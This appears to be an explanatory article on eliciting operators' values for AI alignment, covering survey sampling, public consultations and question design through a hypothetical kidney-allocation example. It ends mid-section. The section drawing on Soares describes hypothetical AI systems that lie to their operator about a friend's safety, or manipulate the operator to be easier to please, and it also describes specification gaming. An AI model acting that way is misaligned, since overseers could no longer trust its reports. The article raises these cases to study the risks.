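# Learning human values from operators: finding sources, asking questions and breaking values into parts

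## What it means to elicit an operator's values

Value elicitation means finding out what a person or group considers important, in enough detail that someone else could act on it. Decision analysts, psychologists and survey researchers have done this for decades, with people both asking and answering the questions. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) took it up later, because a system that acts for people needs some account of what those people care about. They usually treat it as part of value alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave according to human values.

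In a hypothetical example, a hospital's transplant committee has one kidney to give and instructs an AI assistant to rank patients for it. Patient A has waited 3 years and would gain 20 years of life from the transplant, while Patient B has waited 7 years and would gain 10.

The committee is the operator, meaning the person or group that has authority to direct an AI system and whose values the system should act on. A value is something a person considers important and uses to judge options, such as saving as many years of life as possible or respecting people's places in the queue. A preference ranks one option over another, for instance A before B. A member who puts A first may care most about years of life, or she may distrust the hospital's record of B's waiting time or have read A's file last. So a preference may not express a value, and one preference is usually consistent with several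 values. Eliciting the committee's values means finding sources of them and questioning those sources until somebody can state the values or build a model of them.

### How loosely researchers use the word

Much of the alignment literature uses "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably for what a system should align with. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) found this in a review of 172 papers, 85 of them reviewed in full. It proposes that values are the most general and abstract, that people form goals from them in a particular setting, and that preferences are priorities among options, based on both values and goals. The paper adds that an auditor who inspects a goal will not necessarily see which value led to it.

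In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) quantify this complaint by annotating 94 papers. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a substitute for values, and 91% named no particular group of humans whose values the system should follow. Yet 90% treated values as measurable. The sampling explains some of this. The reviewers collected papers that cite four well-known works, all about training models on human comparisons between outputs, so preferences were bound to come up often. McKinlay and colleagues instead searched a database of computer-science publications up to November 2023, with a single person doing the coding, and reached much the same criticism.

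Developers of most widely deployed systems assume that a system that matches people's preferences will also match their values, according to a research brief from the IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) calls this the preferentist approach and disputes it, partly because a ranking leaves out most of what a word like "fairness" means to the person who uses it. In the kidney example, a model fitted to a thousand of the committee's past choices might predict the next one well without showing whether the members care about waiting itself or about the suffering that usually goes with it.

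In the 2025 preprint of their review, McKinlay and colleagues reported no research that explicitly tried to improve how people express values, goals or preferences. That gap is limited to one literature under one label. Decision analysts and survey researchers have worked extensively on this problem, and most of the usable methods come from them.

### Operators, users and other people

Authors also differ on whose wishes count. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, writes of a system's operators, while Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, ask how to build agents that behave in accordance with the *user's* intentions. The difference hardly matters for a personal assistant on a phone, because one person is both operator and user. It matters in the hospital, where the committee sets the policy, a duty surgeon is the user who types the query,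 and patients A and B are affected parties whose lives depend on the result.

A person can be a useful source without having the authority to direct a system. If the committee interviews patients about what waiting for a kidney is like, their answers become evidence, but the patients do not gain the right to instruct the assistant. Even when an operator's values are described accurately, they may be bad, or the people they affect may reject them. McKinlay and colleagues found that alignment papers mostly consider developers and users, and they warn that the values of designers and owners may be over-represented relative to those of less powerful groups. Soares raises the same worry about very powerful systems, arguing that control by a few people would be an extraordinary moral hazard and that such a system ought to serve everyone. He asks whether "everyone" includes children, animals and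 future people, and leaves the question to philosophers.

### Why the committee cannot simply write its values down

The obvious alternative to elicitation is specification, in which the committee writes down what it wants, a programmer turns that into a formula, and the assistant picks whatever scores highest. Soares argues that this goes wrong, and that more capable systems make the problem worse because they find plans the programmers never imagined. He imagines a system told to cure cancer without harming the patient, a goal that doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects.

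Suppose *n* variables describe the outcome and the written goal depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. A system that maximises the score will set any of the other variables to an extreme value if doing so raises the score even slightly. Soares quotes this formulation from the computer scientist Stuart Russell and applies it to a 2001 proposal by Hibbard, who suggested training a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and gestures, and then building a system to maximise recognised happiness. The score counts things that look happy, regardless of their size or moral worth, so it is highest when there are enormous numbers of small, easily made animatronic dolls. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

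The kidney assistant can also go wrong if its formula is "maximise years of life gained". This formula ranks A first, which the committee may well endorse. But it puts no limit on waiting time, so over several hundred kidneys, a patient who would gain 6 years can wait indefinitely behind a stream of patients who would gain 20. If the committee adds a rule that nobody waits more than ten years, some patients will still wait just under ten years.

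Soares objects to patches for roughly this reason. Each patch rules out one way of meeting the stated goal, but the system keeps searching and takes the nearest way that remains. If the designers insist that the happiness come from real humans, the system drugs those humans. If the designers then forbid drugs, it stimulates the pleasure centres of the brain. Designers also can't list the ways they haven't thought of. Soares cites a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, to develop an oscillating circuit. On the real hardware, the algorithm turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines.

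Soares supports the argument with a theorem from linear programming, that the best solution lies at a corner of the permitted region. He offers this only as an intuition, and he sets aside systems that optimise less hard and so might never reach the corner. His conclusion that hand specification is "difficult if not impossible" also depends on a thesis he borrows from Eliezer Yudkowsky and does not defend, that human values have many components and neglecting a single one can destroy nearly all the worth of an outcome. Someone who doubts that thesis can still accept a weaker one, that the committee's members probably cannot list beforehand every consideration that would change their minds about a patient. That is enough to make any formula they write incomplete.

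Language models have changed this somewhat since 2015. An assistant that reads plain English can fill in much of what a formula would omit, such as the requirement that the patient survive the operation. It also has to fill in how much a year of waiting counts against a year of life. If the committee never settled that, the figure comes from the training data or from whatever the developers rewarded.

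Soares proposes specifying values indirectly. Engineers can train a program to recognise a cat in a video from labelled examples, even though nobody can write down a rule for doing so. A value-learning system would similarly use labelled outcomes, with the labels obtained through elicitation, to adjust how it rates the outcomes open to it.

### Knowing what the operators want and acting on it

A system clever enough to see what the committee meant might still not do it. Soares makes this point with an analogy. People understand that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway. Understanding this did not give them a motive to reproduce. In the same way, an assistant could model the committee's wishes accurately and still pursue whatever its designers built it to pursue. The analogy shows only that a system can understand what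 people want without being motivated to do it. How often this happens in systems that engineers build is an empirical question.

Suppose the system does model its operator, extract preferences from the model and rate outcomes by them. Soares sees at least two ways this can fail that matter for designing questions. First, the operator may prefer a course of events because of a false report about it. In his example, the operator's friend must go into hiding. The system abandons the friend somewhere dangerous, spends what it saved on improving the operator's life, and reports that the friend is safe. An operator who believes the report may prefer this to the honest course of events. Second, if the score depends on what the operator wants, the system can raise it by making the operator easier to please. A flat ban on influencing the operator would not help, because every question influences the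 person who answers it.

Elicitation therefore covers only finding out what an operator values. Even if a committee's values were described perfectly, its assistant could still fail to follow the description.

### Sourcing, interrogation and factoring

The names for the stages of value elicitation come from the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research*, a survey that Richard Mallah wrote for a conference and last edited in January 2017. Mallah starts from the same point as Soares and draws largely on the same institute's papers. He calls it implausible, if not impossible, to write out operators' full intentions in machine-readable form, even for simple tasks. The survey maps research topics and reports no experiments. It describes value elicitation in one sentence, as finding sources of values and interrogating them sufficiently to extract the values,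 and then gives a paragraph to each of three parts.

Value sourcing is the choice of what to consult. Mallah suggests starting with as many types of document, stakeholder, organisation and "sapient species" as possible, because good people differ in their values and societies change theirs. He then suggests looking for consistencies to narrow the result. In the kidney example, the sources might include the committee's members, its past decisions and the hospital's written policy.

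Value interrogation is the set of methods for querying a source or detecting values in it. The methods Mallah describes range from asking to watching to scanning. A researcher could ask the members which patient should come first, or sit in on their meetings and record what they do.

In the survey, value factoring means separating ends from means. An elicited value may be instrumental (wanted because it leads to something else), terminal (wanted for its own sake), or narrow and short-term. Mallah proposes that the system prompt people to look for the common roots of their narrower values, so that the person and the system find them together. A member who insists on waiting time might find, when asked why, that she wants patients to trust the list. Mallah cautions that learning terminal values indirectly may take unmanageable amounts of resources.

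"Factoring" has a wider meaning here than in Mallah's paragraph. It also covers splitting a judgement into criteria and weights (years gained, years waited, and how much each counts) and splitting a question into sub-questions that different people or programs can answer separately. All three kinds of factoring replace one hard question with several easier ones, but the pieces may not add up to what the person meant.

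### Two kinds of error

Whatever the method, the answers contain error, and the error comes in two kinds. Random error is variation that shrinks when many answers are averaged together. Systematic bias is error in one direction, and averaging leaves it where it was. For *n* independent answers with standard deviation σ and a shared bias *b*, the expected squared error of the average is

*b*² + σ²/*n*.

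Suppose members rate patient A's priority from 0 to 100, their answers scatter with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the form's wording raises every answer by 5. Averaging sixteen answers reduces the random error to 2 points, but the 5-point error from the wording remains however many answers are averaged.

Reliability is the degree to which a method gives the same answer when it is repeated on another day or by another person. Raw agreement can overstate reliability because some agreement happens by chance. The annotators working with Smart and colleagues agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, but two readers who each answered "no" at random for 79% of papers would agree about 67% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 at chance level to 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.22. Agreement was this low even though the annotators were researchers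 answering a yes-or-no question about a printed text, using a rubric they had written themselves.

Validity is the degree to which a method measures the right thing, and a reliable method can lack it entirely. Soares retells an old machine learning parable about a program trained to tell photographs of woods with hidden tanks from photographs of empty woods. It did very well on pictures held back for testing, then badly on new ones. The photographers had taken one set on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day, and the program had learned to detect brightness. Validity is also harder to check than reliability. A researcher can test reliability by asking the committee the same question twice, but there is no true record of the committee's values to test validity against. The researcher has to compare the answers with other imperfect evidence, such as past decisions or the results of a second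 method. Even then, two methods that agree on familiar patients may disagree on unfamiliar ones.

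## Choosing whom and what to consult

Checking one imperfect source against another helps only if the two have different faults. If the hospital surveys its surgeons and then interviews the same surgeons, both methods will miss whatever surgeons tend not to notice. So before writing any questions, somebody has to decide which people and records to consult and how much each should count. Survey researchers have a standard procedure for this.

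The hospital first defines the population whose values count, say all adults in the region it serves. It then needs a list of its members, which survey researchers call a sampling frame. The patient register is the obvious choice, although it omits anyone who has never seen a doctor. The hospital can then draw a probability sample by picking names from the list at random, so that everyone listed has a known chance of selection, or recruit an opt-in sample by posting a link and accepting anyone who clicks. It then weights the answers so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. Finally, it records who is missing, such as people who were too ill to reply and people the register never listed.

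### A weighting example

Suppose the hospital asks 100 people whether it should rank patients only by years of life gained. Eighty of them are young and 20 are old, but the region's adults are half young and half old.

| Group | Share of sample | Share of population | Weight | Approve the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 80% | 50% | 0.625 | 70% |
| Old | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 30% |

The raw approval figure is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%, a majority only because the sample has too many young people. To correct this, the hospital weights each answer by that group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Each young person's answer gets a weight of 0.625 and each old person's a weight of 2.5, which lowers approval to 50%.

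The correction costs precision, because half of the result now depends on 20 people. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, where *w* is the weight on each answer:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

The weights add up to 100 and their squares to 156.25, so the effective sample size is 10,000 / 156.25 = 64. The hospital's 100 weighted answers are therefore about as precise as 64 unweighted ones. For a figure near 50%, the standard error rises from 5 percentage points to about 6.

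Weighting also assumes that the old people who answered resemble the old people who didn't. Suppose the survey ran online, and old people who use the internet dislike the rule more often than others their age do. If half of all old people approve of it, the region's true approval rate is 60%. Weighting has then moved the estimate from 62%, which was nearly right, to 50%.

Self-selection biases a survey whenever people's opinions affect whether they answer. If half the population approves of a rule, and 12% of its supporters reply but only 8% of its opponents, the survey will show 60% approval. It will show about the same with 100 replies or 100,000, because the bias is systematic.

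Age may also be the wrong characteristic to balance. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, inferred short written descriptions of the values that could explain each rater's judgements and grouped the raters by those descriptions. These groups predicted judgements far better than demographic groupings of the same size did. A hospital could therefore balance its sample on age and gender and still have too few people who care about the queue. It can't easily correct this by weighting, because no census records how many people hold each value.

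The choice of population can matter as much as the weights. If the hospital decides to count only the values of people on the waiting list, and three quarters of them are old, the same answers give 40% approval. We can show statistically that 62% is a poor estimate for the region, but choosing between 50% and 40% is a moral decision about whose views the rule should reflect.

### Gathering widely, then removing inconsistencies

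Mallah describes the two stages in the Future of Life Institute survey using the terms recall and precision, from information retrieval. Recall is the share of relevant items that a search finds, and precision is the share of the items found that are relevant. Suppose people in the region hold ten values that bear on who should get a kidney, and the hospital's sources yield twelve candidate values, eight of which are among those ten. Recall is then 80% and precision is 67%. The other four might come from misread questions or from a stock phrase that somebody copied into the hospital's policy.

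Mallah puts recall first, which makes sense because a later analysis can delete a false value but can't add one that no source mentioned. Nobody has the true list of ten, so the hospital can't calculate its recall. It can, however, keep adding new kinds of source until they stop producing new considerations. Many interview researchers use the same test to decide when to stop.

The second stage, looking for consistencies, is riskier. Two sources may conflict because one made a mistake or because people really disagree. Suppose one nurse thinks the hospital should make up for the late referral of patients from poor districts, and nobody else mentions it. A filter that keeps only what several sources share would discard her point, even if she is the only person consulted who meets those patients. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) report this effect in crowd-written criteria for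 chatbot answers, where the pruned version often reflects the dominant perspectives in the pool.

A more careful hospital would respond to inconsistency by asking again. It could go back to the nurse, find out what she has seen, and keep her point on file, noting how many people share it. Mallah asks for a fair and objective sourcing method but doesn't specify one, and much of the unfairness could enter unnoticed at this stage.

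### What each source can and cannot supply

Only the operators can say what they want the assistant to do. They also know constraints that outsiders miss, such as how quickly a kidney deteriorates. But the committee's ten members can't show how common their views are outside the committee, and they may share a profession, live in the same neighbourhood and overlook the same things.

Developers of chat models can collect many judgements from paid raters by showing them pairs of responses and recording which one they prefer, thousands of times. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes one widely used dataset, HH, in which 115 people made 169,352 comparisons, nearly 1,500 each on average. The dataset's creators did not balance the group by age, gender or ethnicity. Only one person judged each prompt, so a developer can't tell an unusual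 opinion from a mistake. Raters also have no stake in most of what they judge.

A representative sample can show how common a view is and how it varies between groups, but it provides little knowledge of the subject. Most people have never considered how to allocate donated kidneys, for example, and some will form an opinion only because someone asked them.

Experts can provide facts and describe consequences. A transplant physician can estimate how many years Patient A would gain, and an ethicist can point out that ranking by years gained disadvantages people with disabilities. Neither has special authority on how to weigh a year of waiting against a year of life. If the hospital asks its physicians for a single ranking, their answer will mix their medical estimates with their personal values.

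Affected people know what the outcomes are like. Patient B can describe 7 years of dialysis, which perhaps no committee member has experienced. She would also benefit from a rule that rewards waiting, so the hospital can accept her account of dialysis without treating her preferred ranking as impartial. The affected people who are hardest to reach are often those the current rules serve worst, including patients whose doctors never referred them for a transplant.

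Documents and records are cheap, and because they exist before anyone asks a question, the wording of a survey can't have shaped them. But past choices reflect circumstances as well as values. For example, a committee may have passed over a patient because he had a fever that day. Documents also become outdated. Mallah gives the example of an agent built hundreds of years ago and held strictly to the values of its time, whose behaviour would now seem very odd.

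A language model can play any of these people at almost no cost, but researchers disagree about whether its answers are evidence about real people.

### From 115 raters to public consultations

AI developers began to widen the pools of people they consulted in the early 2020s. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, ran Collective Constitutional AI. They asked roughly 1,000 Americans to vote on principles for a chatbot and to propose their own, then trained a model on the result. In 2024 Kirk and colleagues released PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people talked with 21 language models and chose among the models' responses. PRISM records which participant gave each answer, so researchers can study how people differ. Its demographically balanced part covers only 473 people in the United States and Britain.

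The Model Spec is OpenAI's document setting out how its models should behave. By early 2025, the company had run pilot studies with around 1,000 people, which OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described as not yet reflecting broad perspectives. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, reported a fuller consultation of just over 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

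The participants never read the Spec. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 invented prompts on matters where the ideal answer is debatable. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, explained their ranking, and scored a list of criteria. OpenAI generated three of the responses to represent different opinions about the best answer and took the fourth from its own model GPT-4o.

To compare participants' rankings with the Spec, OpenAI gave the Spec to a reasoning model and had it rank the same responses. On average, participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They agreed with it most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

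The 80% is a weaker result than it sounds because it measures agreement with one model's reading of a document that leaves much open. OpenAI acknowledges that a different model might read it differently. The ranking model had also been trained earlier on human preference data, so its rankings may have agreed with the participants on points the Spec doesn't settle.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes, and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the answers and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the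 automated method missed. The automated method handles large numbers of people better. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals from either method, so nobody confirmed that the changes were what the participants had meant.

The proposals then went to internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the announcement, gives the outcomes:

- **Adopted:** a clarification that the model may write political content for a broad audience whatever the topic, politician or party, provided that the content doesn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group in order to manipulate them.
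- **Not adopted:** permission to write political content tailored to particular audiences. Many participants favoured it, but OpenAI cited the risk of political targeting of individuals on a large scale.
- **Deferred:** erotica for consenting adults. A large share of participants supported it, and it matched the company's stated intentions, but OpenAI wanted more research and safeguards first.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for overruling the participants on tailored political content, because they judged one response at a time, and someone who accepts one persuasive leaflet might still object to ten million. But in both examples of unadopted proposals, the public wanted to permit more than OpenAI was ready to allow. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt changes to higher-priority rules in the Spec, so the public has the least influence over the most important rules.

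### How the choice of responses limits what people can say

Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta released the Community Alignment dataset because they were worried about the responses people are given to choose from. If someone must choose between four responses and none reflects her values, her choice will not reveal those values, however representative the sample of people is.

To measure the problem, Zhang, Milli and colleagues first surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or help with writing, and chose among four responses to each. The researchers had picked three of the four to express different values. Their analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional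 and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy.

People within every country differed widely on both dimensions, although most scores lay near the middle. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts in English. Nearly all the models' scores fell in a secular, self-expressive region that contained only 41% of the people's scores. The bias was smaller in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models leaned the other way in Hindi.

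Developers usually create the options for raters by drawing several responses at random from a model. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues drew four at a time, only 15% of the sets, on average across models, contained a response expressing traditional values, and 30% contained one expressing survival values. The figures rose to 60% and 53% when they asked a single model to write four responses together that represent diverse values, a technique they call negatively correlated sampling.

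They also tested whether the variety of responses affects what a model can learn. They built three sets of responses to the prompts from PRISM: one sampled at random from a single model, one with PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and one made with the new technique. Another language model then played a rater who always prefers responses that express a given value, such as tradition. Models fine-tuned on the random samples expressed that value better than their original versions only about as often as chance would predict. Models fine-tuned on the more varied responses did so about 70 to 90% of the time.

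An artificial rater supplied all the preferences in that last experiment, and the same model judged the results. The rater's tastes were perfectly consistent apart from its errors. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the options. The experiment shows that random draws can hide a preference that certainly exists, but it doesn't show how well the method would capture the less consistent preferences of real people.

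For the dataset, Meta hired people through a data-labelling platform and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on education and country. The table uses the researchers' own comparison with the two older datasets.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| People | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| In a language other than English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
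| People in balanced subsets | none | 473, in two countries | 2,215, in five countries |
| Median comparisons per person | unknown | 19 | 67 |
| People per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

With at least ten people on the same prompt, a developer can separate real disagreement from mistakes. In 44% of comparisons the person also explained the choice, which gives some evidence of the value behind the preference. The subsets are balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but the 15,000-person survey also matched education and region, so the researchers call the subsets balanced rather than representative. The contributors are still people who do paid labelling work, so a developer can learn more from the dataset about how people differ than about how many hold each view.

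The same problem would arise in the kidney example if a language model drafted the hospital's questionnaire. If it proposed four rules that all ranked patients by some medical benefit, nobody could vote to give kidneys out by place in the queue.

### Answers that no person gave

Balanced quotas don't help if the respondents aren't real people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that used a language model to fill in surveys. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of the checks researchers use to screen out bad data, including logic puzzles and trick questions designed to catch machines. He concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent response came from a human.

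Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood conflated three cases. In the first, a real person uses a language model to help write an answer. In the second, a person gives a survey link to an AI agent, which operates the web page by itself. In the third, agents are permanent members of a survey company's panel, with no human involved. Westwood demonstrated the second. They argue that the third is much harder, because survey companies track identities, devices and behaviour over many surveys. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply, and one of its authors works for the survey company Prolific, which another used to advise. The distinction is still useful, because a demonstration that an agent can pass a survey doesn't show how many agents are taking surveys.

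Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on several AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five tests that people rarely failed but ordinary agents often failed. One checks for unnatural typing rhythms, and another hides an instruction in transparent text that only a machine would read. Of the in-person participants, 2.4% failed at least one of the five.

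They then ran the survey on seven online platforms. The failure rate was 6% on Prolific, which was not statistically distinguishable from the in-person rate, and between 8.6% and 19.6% on five others. On MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, it was 41%. If the tests catch every agent and real people fail as rarely online as in person, about 40% of the MTurk responses came from agents. If the tests catch only two thirds of agents, the rate for one agent that had a human helping it, the figure would be about 60%. Careless or dishonest people may also fail the tests, which would make the true figure lower.

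These responses can change a survey's findings. The researchers asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among the in-person participants. When they removed the responses that had failed a test, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. Suppose one in ten answers to the hospital's survey comes from agents that always approve of ranking by years gained, and real people divide evenly. Measured approval will then be 55%, and recruiting more people from the same platform won't correct the error.

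The agents that these tests miss may be rare. When Zhang, Walatka and colleagues gave one expert full knowledge of the tests, the resulting agent was never caught, but it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. This is good evidence that nobody would use it to earn money. It is less reassuring for a survey that decides how an AI system behaves, because the reward is then influence over the system, and 1,000 fake responses would cost about $6,230 to run. An attacker would still have to create 1,000 credible accounts, so the identity checks that Rothschild and colleagues describe would probably matter more than the tests inside the survey.

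Real people who borrow a model's words are harder to detect. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Such copying suggests outside help but doesn't prove it, since some people copy text for harmless reasons. Outside help matters for value elicitation because people use open-ended questions to explain their reasons. A participant might rank the patients sincerely and then paste in a justification she never held. Given the leanings that Zhang, Milli and colleagues found in English, such text would probably make the public look more secular and individualistic than it is.

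Older forms of fraud also continue. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes the researcher Litman's evidence of a worldwide trade in survey accounts. Some respondents who looked like bots were people in another country who knew little English and wanted the payment. A survey with quotas by country can therefore fill a quota with people who live elsewhere.

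Probability samples offer some protection against fraud, because a fraudster can't volunteer for them. *Public opinion trends in American society* makes this argument for two large American surveys, which draw fresh samples and conduct some interviews face to face. Such surveys also avoid professional respondents, who take many surveys and may differ from everyone else. But these surveys are slow and expensive, and many people selected decline to take part. The hospital needs only a few hundred answers from one region, so posting letters to names from the register is probably worth the cost.

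### Simulated respondents

Some researchers use language models in place of respondents. They give a model a description of a person, such as her age, region and politics, and ask it to answer as she would. When the description comes from a real person's earlier answers, they often call the result a digital twin.

Some evidence supports doing this. *Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4* cites research in which models reproduced the range of answers given by many subgroups of the population. In another study it cites, models predicted individual participants' answers about as accurately as the participants repeated them two weeks later. This is a fair standard for a model because people don't always answer the same way twice. A third study found that adding simulated answers to real ones made estimates of public opinion more accurate.

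Other tests have gone less well. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a comparison between language models and 60 demographic groups in the United States, based on high-quality opinion polls. The models' own answers differed substantially from the groups'. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually brought its answers closer to that group's, but only modestly. *Simulating Public Opinion* attributes this to the lack of detail in demographic descriptions and adds people's attitudes and moral views to them, which fits Sorensen's finding that values predict judgements better than demographics do. This weakens the case for replacing elicitation with simulation, because the simulation works better once somebody has asked the person about her values.

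A model can also score high on accuracy while missing differences within a group. In the earlier example, 70% of the young and 30% of the old approve of the rule. A model that gives the most likely answer for each person will predict that every young person approves and every old person disapproves. It will be right about 70% of individuals, and if the population is half young and half old, it will also get the total approval of 50% exactly right. But it will miss the young people who oppose the rule and the old people who support it, whose reasons may be the ones the committee most needs to hear.

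Training a language model to be an assistant seems to make this worse. Sorensen found that current methods of training models to follow instructions make them less able to match the spread of answers in a population, and more likely to settle on one answer where many are valid. Models without this training match the spread better but are harder to use. He developed a training method that improved both, so the flattening comes at least partly from how developers train these systems, and later models may flatten answers less.

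Simulating people's answers is most defensible when a mistake would do little harm. *Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4* uses simulated answers only to prepare a questionnaire that real people then complete. The hospital could likewise test its survey on simulated patients to find confusing questions, then discard their answers. If it used those answers to decide between A and B, it would be relying on a model's guess about people it could have asked.

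### When a few operators hold all the control

However widely the hospital consults, somebody still decides what to do with the answers. Mallah warns that operators with total control over a superintelligent system would hold unprecedented power, a danger Soares also raised. Better elicitation doesn't remove this danger and could increase it, because the more faithfully such a system follows its operators' values, the more everyone else is subject to them.

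One approach is to consult widely. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents public feedback as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. But consultation lets people inform a decision without giving them a share in making it. In its 2025 survey, OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and decided which changes to accept. The company lists legitimacy among the study's limitations, because people may find the automated steps hard to interpret. It also released the data, so outsiders can compare what the participants wanted with what the company did. This makes it harder for a company to ignore the public without being noticed, though it could still choose to do so openly.

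Another reply is to limit what operators can make a system do. Mallah describes a design with firm core values that its builders specify, and softer values that the system learns later and checks against the core. The kidney assistant might then refuse to rank patients by wealth, even if the committee ordered it to. This moves some power from the committee to whoever writes the core. It is a real safeguard if a separate body, such as a legislature, writes the core, but a weak one if the company operating the system does.

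A defender of operators can also point out that the objection concerns extremely powerful systems. Transplant committees already decide who receives a kidney, and they answer to hospital managers and courts. An assistant that only drafts their rankings adds little to their power. This defence gets weaker as a system takes over more of the work, because fewer surgeons and clerks are left who could refuse a bad order.

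There is also a practical reason to keep some authority with a few people. If the hospital discovers that its waiting times are wrong, somebody must be able to stop the assistant that afternoon without a public consultation. But that person needs only the power to stop it, so the hospital can give a duty manager that power and still require a much wider group to agree before anyone changes the values the assistant uses to rank patients.

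## Kinds of question and what each answer reveals

Once the hospital has decided whom to consult, somebody has to write the questions. The form of a question limits what its answer can show. The table lists seven kinds of question as they might be put to a member of the transplant committee.

| Kind of question | What the member sees | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Patient A's file and a scale from 0 to 100 | 70 |
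| Pairwise comparison | The files of A and B | A before B |
| Full ranking | The files of four patients | A, C, B, D |
| Trade-off | Both files, with A's years of life left blank | "At 18 years I couldn't choose" |
| Value questionnaire | Short descriptions of people, none about kidneys | "Very much like me" |
| Open question | "What should decide who gets a kidney?" | "How ill they are" |
| Hypothetical | A situation she has never met | "Then waiting would matter less" |

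### Ratings, comparisons and rankings

A rating seems to give the most information because it puts every patient on one scale. If the member gives A 70 and B 60, the hospital learns which patient the member favors and may learn by how much. But people use scales differently. A colleague who feels just as strongly might give 95 and 94, so it is safer to compare one member's ratings with each other than with anyone else's. A patient rated 80 also doesn't necessarily deserve a kidney twice as much as one rated 40.

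Comparison questions don't need a scale. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that in some domains people could compare two options more easily than they could score one, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning what people preferred. Their raters could also answer that the options were equally good, or that they couldn't compare them. The hospital should probably offer both of these answers, because when a form forces a choice, an indifferent person's answer looks exactly like a preference.

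A single ranking of *n* patients gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so ranking four patients gives six. These comparisons are not independent evidence, because if the member misreads A's file, all three that involve A may be wrong. Statisticians often treat a ranking instead as a series of choices, in which the member picks the first patient from four, the next from the remaining three, and then one from the last two.

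### Trade-off questions

A trade-off question asks how much of one thing a person would give up for another. Health economists use two standard versions to score life in poor health on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1.

In the standard gamble, the member imagines choosing between ten years on dialysis and a treatment that gives her ten years of full health with probability *p* and otherwise kills her at once. The interviewer varies *p* until she is indifferent between the two. If full health is worth 1 and death 0, the gamble is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, so indifference at *p* = 0.8 means life on dialysis is worth 0.8 to her.

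The time trade-off leaves out the risk. She chooses between ten years on dialysis and a shorter time in full health, and the interviewer varies the shorter time. If she is indifferent at seven years, the value is 7/10 = 0.7. The two methods can give different values even when she answers both honestly. Someone who dislikes gambling will demand a high *p* before risking her life, and someone who cares little about distant years will readily give them up.

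The committee can apply the same idea to its own problem. Patient B would gain 10 years and has waited 7, while A has waited 3. The member is asked how many years A would have to gain before she couldn't choose between them. If she answers 18, then 8 extra years of life balance 4 extra years of waiting, so a year of waiting counts for as much as two years of life. One answer is enough to work this out, but the result depends heavily on her getting the number right. An answer of 15 would make a year of waiting worth 1.25 years of life, and an answer of 20 would make it worth 2.5.

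### Questionnaires and open questions

Value questionnaires try to measure what people care about in general. The best known come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory distinguishes 19 basic values, such as tradition and achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh gave his 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire to 959 Americans in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026). Each item describes a person, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how similar that person is to them.

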